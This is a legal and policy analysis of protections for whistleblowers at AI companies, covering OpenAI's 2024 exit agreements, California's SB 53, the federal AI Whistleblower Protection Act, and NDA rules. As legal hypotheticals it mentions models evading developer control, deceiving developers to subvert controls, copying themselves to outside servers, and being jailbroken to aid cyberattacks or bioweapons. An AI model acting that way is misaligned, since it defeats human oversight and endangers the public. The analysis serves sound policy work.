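# How to Protect AI Whistleblowers: Legal and Policy Analyses Since the 2024 "Right to Warn" Letter

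## The gap in the law and the proposals to fill it

AI whistleblower law governs how companies that build artificial intelligence may treat insiders who report dangers or wrongdoing there. An insider is anyone with non-public knowledge of such a company's work, whether an employee, former employee, contractor or outside tester. A report is a protected disclosure when the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making it. Retaliation is that punishment, which may be dismissal, demotion, threats or the loss of pay or shares. US lawmakers paid little attention to AI insiders until May 2024, when the public learned about the agreements that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was asking departing employees to sign.

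### The exit agreements and the letter

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams, where he worked mainly on forecasting. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which included a non-disparagement clause that barred him from ever criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts, and a broad non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering confidential information. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the shares an employee has already earned. Kokotajlo estimated that his made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

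He disclosed this on the forum LessWrong on 11 May, and six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, reconstructs these events. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them. Outsiders had not heard of them because the agreement also barred signatories from acknowledging that it existed.

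OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company told former employees that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Both commitments were company policy, which OpenAI could change again. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the law that had let OpenAI propose such terms had not changed, and that any other AI company could still propose them.

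On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of them still at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to promise to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, create an anonymous process for raising concerns, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

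The letter asked for voluntary promises, but its lasting influence on legislation came from its claim about existing law. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they deal with unlawful conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the group were "not yet regulated".

### US law as it stood

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), surveys the existing protections. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead protected workers in particular industries, including railways, food, aviation, nuclear power and mining. Some of these statutes cover reports of more than lawbreaking. Railway workers, for example, are protected when they report hazardous conditions. The Whistleblower Protection Act similarly protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific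 danger" to public health or safety. That act would cover a government scientist who reports such a danger after finding it while testing an AI model, but not the company engineer who built the model.

The federal statutes most useful to AI insiders come from financial regulation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids retaliation against employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities, bank, mail or wire fraud to a supervisor or the government. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the commodities regulator, and offers them awards if their information leads to successful enforcement. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says AI employees can use Dodd-Frank when a publicly traded or SEC-registered company breaks securities law in deploying, marketing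 or seeking investors for its technology.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements unlawfully discouraged reports to regulators. The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a further argument in the complaint, that a company commits securities fraud when it breaks its public safety commitments, because it misleads its investors. The paper adds that if a company made no safety commitments and built dangerous models anyway, its employees would have no fraud to report.

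California law matters more than any federal statute, because most companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids public and private employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for employees of frontier companies, but it covers only reports of violations. In LawAI's example, a company's own tests show that its model, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round the safeguards), can give highly effective help to someone making a bioweapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests tells the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect that employee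 unless the release broke some law.

Such reckless conduct might be illegal under some law, but that is little help to an employee who has to decide beforehand whether to speak. Bullock and Arnold discuss a similar case, in which the model can plan devastating cyberattacks and the company publicly misstates its test results. They accept that an enterprising prosecutor might secure a conviction after a disaster, because US criminal law contains some very broad offences.

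Where no statute applies, a dismissed employee may still have a claim under the common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states that recognise some exception for dismissals contrary to public policy. LawAI says whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety or law enforcement, though even a lawyer may struggle to predict the result. Wilson and colleagues are more pessimistic because courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation, so the exception may not help when the reported conduct breaks no statute. The exception also addresses dismissal, so it may not cover threats like OpenAI's in 2024 to take equity from people who were already leaving.

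An insider who keeps their job may still be sued or prosecuted over trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover an engineer who sends test data to a newspaper, because that disclosure is not confidential. Nor does it cover sending the data confidentially to a federal agency if the danger it reveals is lawful. Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret, so an insider could often give the warning without revealing any secrets. That seems plausible, but an insider who relied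 on it could face serious liability if a court disagreed.

The letter's claim does not hold in some states. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the exception to the rule that state laws protect only reports of legal violations. LawAI's survey adds Illinois, whose statute protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The gap is therefore widest for private employees in California, who include most of the people building frontier models.

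The gap has also narrowed a little since 2024, because more AI conduct is now regulated. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier companies to report critical safety incidents and to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A California employee who reports that the company concealed such an incident is now reporting a violation of the law, so section 1102.5 should apply. But Bullock (2026) observes in *Congress Should Do Something* that a company can comply with the California law by publishing a framework that contains almost nothing, and gives Elon Musk's xAI as an example. A danger that the framework doesn't mention may still be lawful.

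### Who has written since, and from what standpoint

The literature is small. Two lawyers, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold, wrote most of LawAI's contributions. They want to protect warnings about dangers that break no law, but would have those warnings go to the government, partly to keep trade secrets safe. Bullock describes himself as "an AI safety guy" and works on risks to national security and public safety.

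AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, start from the insider's position in their proposals and focus on the fears that keep insiders silent. AIWI also advises employees who are deciding whether to speak. In June 2025, Wilson and colleagues openly argued for passing a particular federal bill. They came from four organisations: CARMA, the Center for AI Policy (an advocacy group), Psst.org (a service for people with public-interest information) and OAISIS (a support organisation for AI insiders). Karl Koch, then of OAISIS and now head of AIWI, and Abra Ganz of CARMA co-wrote that paper and, with Raqda Sayidali, the 2026 article.

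Governor Gavin Newsom asked the California working group for its report in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader AI safety bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular legislation. Its section on whistleblowers sets out the questions a drafter must answer and suggests that legislators consider covering more than violations of law, since a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any statute. It deliberately leaves out NDAs and enforcement.

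Green-Lowe, Fehrenbach and Reddish published "Silicon Sentinels" in the *Liberty University Law Review*, and Kiefer followed with a law journal note in 2025. Wilson and colleagues take several of their legal points from "Silicon Sentinels", including their reading of the public policy exception, so agreement between the two is weaker support than independent agreement would be. None of the policy groups opposes protecting AI whistleblowers, though they disagree about scope and method. The case against protection therefore has to be drawn largely from their concessions.

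### What governments would gain, and what companies would pay

All these papers argue that people inside AI companies know about risks that outsiders cannot easily see. Bullock and Arnold put it most directly, writing that the only people who know enough to identify a model's risks will often be those who helped create it, and that fear of retaliation keeps them quiet. Wilson and colleagues argue that the imbalance is worse in AI than elsewhere because capabilities change quickly, the inner workings of models are opaque, and government agencies employ few people with the technical training to follow. Outsiders mostly know only what companies choose to tell them. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of major developers' openness, in which the average scores were 34% for training data, 31% for the steps they take against risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

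The evidence that whistleblowers would fill this gap comes from other industries. Bullock and Arnold's main example is the SEC, which has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012. Insiders are worth that much to the regulator even though securities trading is heavily regulated and comparatively well understood. I would not apply the figure directly to AI.

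The figure does not apply directly to AI, though. The SEC pays for information and has many rules to enforce with it, while the leading federal AI bill offers no awards and would operate where few rules exist. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) concedes part of this point, saying that protections matter a great deal but that giving an agency the power to act on the reports it receives is equally important.

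Bullock and Arnold's 2025 argument is now partly out of date. They wrote that safety evaluations, outside audits and incident reports were mostly voluntary in the United States and were unlikely to become mandatory soon. Three states have since legislated, and according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This probably changes the role of insiders more than it reduces the need for them. Bullock warns that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees will compete to be lenient, and employees who know what an auditor never saw are one of the few checks on that.

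LawAI also claims that whistleblower protection burdens companies very little. Bullock and Arnold (2025) called such protections "light-touch" in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the working group's draft. In their later article, they argue that a ban on retaliation does not delay a product or prescribe a safety practice, and that a company complies by not retaliating against people who lawfully report to the government. As evidence, they note that commentators who usually oppose AI regulation, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball, reacted favourably to California's whistleblower bill.

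This argument is convincing for a simple ban on retaliation with confidential reports to officials, but less so for broader proposals. Bommasani and colleagues note that covering contractors and other third parties may require developers to create extra reporting channels, and Wilson and colleagues would also require companies to inform staff of their rights. LawAI accepts that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee, and could spread knowledge of dangerous capabilities. Wilson and colleagues reply that there are few known cases of whistleblowers harming a company by revealing trade secrets. But those cases arose mostly under laws that do not protect public disclosure of secrets, so their small number is weak evidence of what would happen under a law that did.

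### From proposals to bills

California legislated first, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which revived whistleblower provisions from the vetoed SB 1047. LawAI judged that the bill's drafters aimed to minimise controversy rather than give the strongest protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments then narrowed who qualifies. Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It protects some warnings about catastrophic risk even when no one has broken a law.

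Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons described the bill's purpose as protecting current and former AI employees who disclose violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House version. Obernolte had also led the effort to stop states from regulating AI, which suggests the proposal had broad appeal. In 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which offered whistleblowers much weaker protection. Bullock objects that it protected only reports of federal violations, which state laws, including California's,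 already cover.

As of December 2026, SB 53 is in force, but the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January. In June Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues thought was its best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment remains a proposal unless the enacted defence bill contains it. Attention has meanwhile moved to three larger bills on frontier AI. Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July and based on the core of their earlier draft, left out the whistleblower section, and Trahan has since revised the bill. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have circulated a draft of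 the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills does not mention whistleblowers, and neither does the SAFE AI announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). None of the three would override stronger state laws, so Californian insiders would keep their protection under SB 53 and section 1102.5 whichever passed.

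## Choosing which warnings and which people to protect

SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act both protect more than reports of lawbreaking, but they differ in how large the danger must be and who may report it.

### The tests for a protected warning

The oldest test, which California's section 1102.5 still uses, is whether the insider reported a violation of law. Courts know how to apply it, but it doesn't cover warnings about dangers that break no law.

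SB 53 adds protection for reports of a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

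- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm caused in another way does not count, however large it is. In 2025, when SB 53 was still a draft, LawAI illustrated this with the example of a model that gives terrorists excellent guidance on conventional explosives. The enacted law would not count that harm either.

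The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the enacted law, also criticizes the size threshold. Under the law's wording, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report, whereas New York protects warnings about serious harm to one person. The single-incident rule might also exclude a risk of hundreds of deaths if they would occur at different times and through separate channels. LawAI also worries that uncertainty will keep people quiet, because a safety tester can often tell that a capability is dangerous but rarely whether the damage would be $800 million or $1.2 billion. The early draft set the casualty figure at 100, so the final law is slightly more protective on this point.

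The "substantial and specific danger" test doesn't require a minimum number of casualties or restrict how the harm could come about. It already applies to federal employees and to workers in Illinois and New York. AIWI recommends the same approach for AI, protecting reports of dangers to safety, health or national security "independent of pathway". Gantt, a Harvard law student who has argued for the federal bill, gives the hypothetical example of an employee who disclosed early on that some chatbots induce emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. That danger would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but Gantt considers it a substantial and specific danger to public health.

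California's working group suggested another test in its draft report, which seemed to protect reports of risky conduct only if the conduct violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since a company without a policy could not be reported for violating it. SB 53 has a milder version of the same problem, because employees can later report a company for breaking any firm commitment in its safety framework.

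### How sure the insider must be

Good faith requires only that the whistleblower honestly believed the report, while reasonable belief requires that a person in the whistleblower's position could sensibly have believed it. Either standard can protect someone whose report turns out to be wrong. Suppose a tester reads a log and sincerely concludes that a model has copied itself to an outside server, when any colleague would have seen that the log came from a simulation. Only a good-faith law protects the tester.

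| Law or bill | Lawful dangers it covers | Belief required | People covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California section 1102.5 | None | Reasonable cause to believe | Employees |
| SB 53 | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause to believe | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Illinois statute | Substantial and specific danger | Good faith | Employees |
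| New York statute | Substantial and specific danger | Reasonable belief | Employees and contractors |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Substantial and specific danger | Reasonable belief | Federal employees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Reasonable belief | Current and former employees and contractors |

Commentators sometimes blur the good-faith and reasonable-belief standards. Princeton CITP describes the federal bill as requiring good faith, although the bill says "reasonably believes". LawAI's 2025 design guide recommended good faith, while Bullock and Arnold's comments to the working group that spring suggested the reasonable-belief wording.

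For most AI warnings, the choice between a good-faith and a reasonable-belief standard probably matters less than the choice of danger test. Sensible researchers often read the same evaluation differently, and a reasonable-belief standard allows for that. Mixing the two standards in one law causes more trouble. SB 53 lets covered employees use a company's anonymous internal channel if they act in good faith, but forbids retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI notes that an honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 when the company punishes them.

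### One cyberattack, several answers

Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack case shows how much the danger tests differ. Evaluators running a routine test find that a company's new model will plan and carry out cyberattacks after a little jailbreaking. They believe the attacks would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misstates the test results. An employee then confidentially reports the real results to a government agency.

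The release itself may have been legal, so a violation-of-law test gives the employee little to rely on.

The employee does not qualify under SB 53's catastrophic-risk test either. Damage of $50 million is far below the $1 billion threshold, and the employee cannot add several attacks together to reach it. An attack on hospitals or water supplies might injure more than 50 people, but the evaluators predicted only financial and infrastructure damage.

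Even a far larger attack might not qualify, because LawAI reads the law as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, and in this example somebody has to jailbreak the model. The statute's test is whether the model acted without meaningful oversight, so an employee could argue that an attack qualifies if the attacker only gave the model a target and left it to run, though few would risk their jobs on that argument.

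The substantial-and-specific test produces the opposite result. It protects the employee because they have test data showing a particular capability, a likely target and serious expected damage. An employee in Illinois would have this protection today.

The Californian employee may still be protected because the company made false statements. SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from misstating how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, but a company that had seen the test results could hardly use that exemption. Employees in any role may report a breach of these rules to the government under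 section 1102.5.

The same $1 billion definition also weakens the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company announced that its tests had found no catastrophic risk, the announcement might be literally true even if they had found risks that fall outside that definition.

The ban on misstating framework compliance is more promising. If the company promised in its framework to test for dangerous cyber capabilities and fix what the tests found, then falsely said it had done so, the employee could report a violation regardless of the expected damage. State law therefore still protects some employees, depending on the company's revenue, what it promised in its framework and exactly what it told the public.

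In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only large frontier developer and xAI as the only other publicly known frontier developer. Both categories require a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both probably include more companies now.

### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect insiders who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. It would also protect those who report "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

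In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a joint analysis for AIWI and CARMA, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about responding to a danger. They say no other federal whistleblower law contains them. Federal employees need to show only the danger, under wording that courts have interpreted for three decades, but an AI insider would also have to show that the response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and Gitau and colleagues expect courts to take years to settle the meaning. Until then, an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the whistleblower had no protection.

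Bullock and Arnold, lawyers at LawAI, wrote in 2025 that the bill met almost all of LawAI's recommendations, and Bullock called it the "gold standard" in July 2026. They quote the disputed phrase as part of the bill's main achievement but do not address the objection that the extra words weaken it.

The complaint about a double burden seems somewhat overstated. The bill also protects reports of conduct the insider "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, so a whistleblower would have to prove only that it was reasonable to think the company's response was inadequate.

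The complaint about a built-in defence is harder to dismiss. In the cyberattack example, the company did add safeguards, and its lawyers would call them a response. The summary from Senator Chris Coons's office refers simply to "failures to respond", which, read literally, would favour the company even more.

A responsible company should most want to hear the first warning, when an engineer discovers a danger and immediately tells a supervisor. Read literally, the bill also might not protect that warning, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond to the danger.

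Congress would lose little by deleting the extra requirement. There are reasons to keep it, since nearly every frontier model has some dangerous capability, and staff have little to report once a developer has found and fixed a problem. But the words "substantial" and "specific" already exclude most complaints of these kinds.

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As written, it would not protect a researcher who reports a breach of SB 53's framework rules. Section 1102.5 protects employees under California law who report such a breach, but not employees whose contracts fall under another state's law. Gitau and colleagues admit that their proposal would complicate the statute. They also want to protect people who help a colleague make a report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

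### Speculative and long-term risks

Many of the people who signed the 2024 letter feared that humans would eventually lose control of advanced AI. Such a general warning would probably fail every test described here. It alleges no violation, and SB 53 requires both a "foreseeable and material" risk and a specific danger. Bullock and Arnold concede that, "for better or worse", the federal bill would probably not protect warnings about "highly speculative future harms" either.

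SB 53 can protect an insider who reports an observed act of deception by a model, but not one who only forecasts that later models will deceive people. Developers must report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody has been harmed. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to report such an event may tell the authorities.

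Some limit of this kind is sensible, because a law that protected every prediction about AI would cover ordinary disagreements over research strategy. But the limit may leave a warning about loss of control unprotected until there are signs that control is already being lost.

### The European requirement of a breach

In *Filling the A.I. Gap*, Kiefer (2025) argues that neither EU nor US law protects employees who expose AI practices that are unsafe but not explicitly illegal. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields. It defines breaches fairly broadly, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, but the report must still concern an existing rule.

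Since August 2026, the directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Kiefer's description of the test remains correct, since the insider must still report a breach. But the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", so a company that ignores a serious danger from such a model may be breaking the law.

In Europe, the employee in the cyberattack example would have a good argument that the weak safeguards were themselves a breach, and would not have to meet a $1 billion threshold. So the gap Kiefer describes is now narrower for frontier models, but it remains for less powerful models and for dangers too limited to count as systemic.

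### Which people the law should cover

LawAI called the range of people the early SB 53 draft protected "close to ideal". It included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. LawAI thought this was important because outside testers, some of them volunteers, would be well placed to discover new risks.

The legislature abandoned that approach in early September 2025. Under the final text, only a "covered employee", one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", may report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall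 the details.

LawAI says it is unclear whom the definition covers. The listed incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if it results in loss of property, so the definition could be read to cover anyone working on information security. It could also be read to cover only the safety team, or even just the members who work on catastrophic risks. Daniel Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI was mainly forecasting, and a court could plausibly decide either way on whether a similar employee would be covered today.

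An engineer who trains models and notices one evading its controls may well fall outside the definition. Outside evaluators and most contractors also fall outside it, although LawAI thinks a court might be persuaded to treat someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee. Unlike the EU directive, SB 53 doesn't protect whistleblowers' relatives. LawAI considers this lack of protection a real deterrent in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

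Several early supporters of the bill were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrowing threatened transparency in a barely regulated industry. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the protection for internal reports and the requirement to post notices of employees' rights, but found the law inadequate.

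SB 53's list of incidents determines which employees are covered, and a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. Employees outside the definition of a covered employee can still report violations of SB 53. Jason Winshell's Public Press article goes too far in saying that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. Gandhi told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, which were worried about trade secrets and whistleblowers drawing them into disputes. Another advantage, according to LawAI, is that safety staff are likely to make better-informed reports.

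Neither argument justifies such a narrow definition. It still covers safety and security staff, who know some of a company's most sensitive secrets, so excluding their colleagues does little to protect those secrets. And the reasonable-cause requirement already deals with badly informed reports, whoever makes them.

Gantt prefers the federal bill largely because it avoids this problem. The bill would cover all current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, and would not be limited to frontier developers or even to AI companies. For example, a hospital technician who reported a dangerous diagnostic model could qualify for protection.

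The bill still leaves a gap for outside evaluators. Frontier companies often let independent organisations test a model before release, sometimes without paying them. The researchers who run these tests may learn that the company has reported their results selectively or released the model despite warnings. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, and the AI company does not pay these researchers. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect any person or organisation that a company gives access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement.

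They cite the precedent of *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's contractors and subcontractors as well as the company's own staff. Congress had already extended the section to employees of subsidiaries after the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary.

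*Lawson* supports the principle that protection should depend on the work a person does, but it does not go as far as the proposal. The *Lawson* plaintiffs said their own employers had retaliated against them. The federal bill appears to cover that situation already, because an evaluation organisation that pays its researchers would count as their employer. The bill does not stop the AI company from punishing the whole organisation by refusing it access to the next model. Congress would need new wording to prevent that, and *Lawson* offers little guidance on how to write it.

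## Limiting confidentiality agreements and deterring retaliation

An insider may qualify for protection and still stay silent because of a contract they have signed.

### Why unenforceable NDAs still silence people

US courts usually let adults sign away their rights, though they sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. An engineer deciding whether to report a dangerous model can't know what a court would do. The engineer might have to pay damages, and might have to pay a lawyer for years even if the court refuses to enforce the NDA. Bullock and Arnold therefore think the threat of a lawsuit can deter a whistleblower even if the company would eventually lose.

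A company may silence its staff in this way without intending to. LawAI points out that some employers may choose very broad NDAs to be safe, and that very few people seriously consider turning down a job over the hiring paperwork.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined the problem across industries in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (GAO-26-107650, March 2026). It interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs can discourage reports if they don't name the channels an employee may use. This can happen even when a court would probably not enforce the agreement, because employees may not know that. Some specialists also mentioned the fear of an expensive legal battle, and one mentioned blacklisting,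 which can shut a person out of a field.

Sayidali and colleagues say the GAO found that sweeping NDAs chill reporting, which slightly overstates the evidence. The GAO relayed what experienced people told it. It did not survey employees, estimate how many reports NDAs prevent, or choose the six organisations at random. Still, the specialists' account is plausible and fits what happened at OpenAI, whose exit terms stayed out of the news for about seven years. OpenAI also had a stronger means of enforcing its NDA than a lawsuit. It could cancel an employee's shares without going to court, and the employee would have to sue to get them back.

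### Courts, anti-waiver clauses and bans

Lawmakers could let courts decide which NDAs are enforceable, leaving agreements that protect real trade secrets intact. Government agencies could reduce the uncertainty a little by publishing their views, though this would reassure only the employees who heard about them. In 2023, for example, the Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Competition declared that contract terms impeding its investigations are unenforceable.

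An anti-waiver clause more clearly prevents companies from using NDAs against whistleblowers. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, employees cannot waive their whistleblower rights through "any agreement, policy form, or condition of employment", and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has nearly the same wording. If an employee reports a danger to the Attorney General and the company dismisses them for breaking an NDA, the company cannot use the NDA as a defence. Bullock and Arnold think this clause clearly resolves the issue. Sayidali and colleagues disagree, because the clause helps only people who have already spoken. A company also loses nothing by keeping an unenforceable NDA in its contracts, and the NDA will still deter employees who don't know the law.

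The SEC's Rule 21F-17 goes further. As quoted by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2024), it bars "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to enforce one, can break the rule. The SEC can therefore punish a company for its contracts even if they never stopped anyone from reporting. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar ban to the AI bill. A company would break it just by imposing or maintaining an agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict protected reports.

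The GAO counts 32 SEC actions over attempts to impede reporting between 2011 and November 2024. Eleven came in the 2024 fiscal year, the most in any year. J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the largest penalty, $18 million, in January 2024. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the firm had asked retail clients to sign confidential releases if it had given them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. Bloomberg Tax's *JPMorgan’s ‘Eye-Opening’ Penalty Signals SEC Whistleblower Focus* (2024) describes the case as among the first over customer agreements, after a series over employee agreements. Penalties were smaller in the employee cases, which are closer to the situation at AI companies.

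This record is good evidence that an agency can enforce such a ban, but weaker evidence that a ban changes what companies put in their agreements. Sayidali and colleagues themselves say that companies keep writing unenforceable NDAs because the NDAs work. And the SEC was already enforcing its rule when OpenAI apparently adopted the exit terms that led to the 2024 complaint.

A ban on restrictive NDAs at AI companies would also need an enforcer. The SEC brings its own cases, whereas the AI bill relies on workers complaining to the Labor Department. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints, told the GAO that it takes no direct action against restrictive NDAs unless an employer uses them to retaliate. An employee who signs an NDA and says nothing has lost no pay, so they have little reason to complain. Gitau and colleagues propose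 fines for violating the bill's retaliation section, and Congress would have to make sure those fines also covered the ban.

The main argument for the weaker option, made by LawAI, is that declaring NDAs unenforceable may be less controversial than prohibiting them. A ban would also make the bill more burdensome, because AI employers would have to review their contracts, and the proposed text includes "discourage", a vague word on which to base a fine.

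The review need not be difficult, though. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advises financial companies to state explicitly that their confidentiality clauses do not cover communications with government authorities. One such sentence in an AI company's NDA would meet most of the requirement, and employees would learn about their rights when they sign. If Congress will accept only one measure, the anti-waiver clause is more important, because without it a court might enforce the NDA. But the ban addresses the fear that the specialists described to the GAO, so it seems worth some controversy.

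Neither measure would have freed Daniel Kokotajlo to criticise OpenAI in public. Both cover only the reports that the bill protects, which go to officials or to people inside the company. OpenAI could have kept its non-disparagement clause and added an exception for those reports.

An early draft of California's SB 53 prohibited "any rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented whistleblowing. LawAI warned that this wording probably would not cover an NDA with an individual employee unless the NDA resulted from a broader company policy. As Gantt notes, the enacted law also names contracts, so a developer cannot avoid it by putting the restriction in individual exit agreements. But this prohibition protects only the safety staff whom SB 53 covers. LawAI's warning may also apply to Section 1102.5, which forbids internal policies against whistleblowing.

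### What a punished worker must prove and can win

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. The bill borrows its burdens of proof from an aviation whistleblower statute. The worker must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though not necessarily the main one. The employer can then escape liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. For example, a researcher dismissed for missed deadlines two months after a report would win if the report played some part in the decision, unless the company could convincingly show that it would have dismissed them for the deadlines alone.

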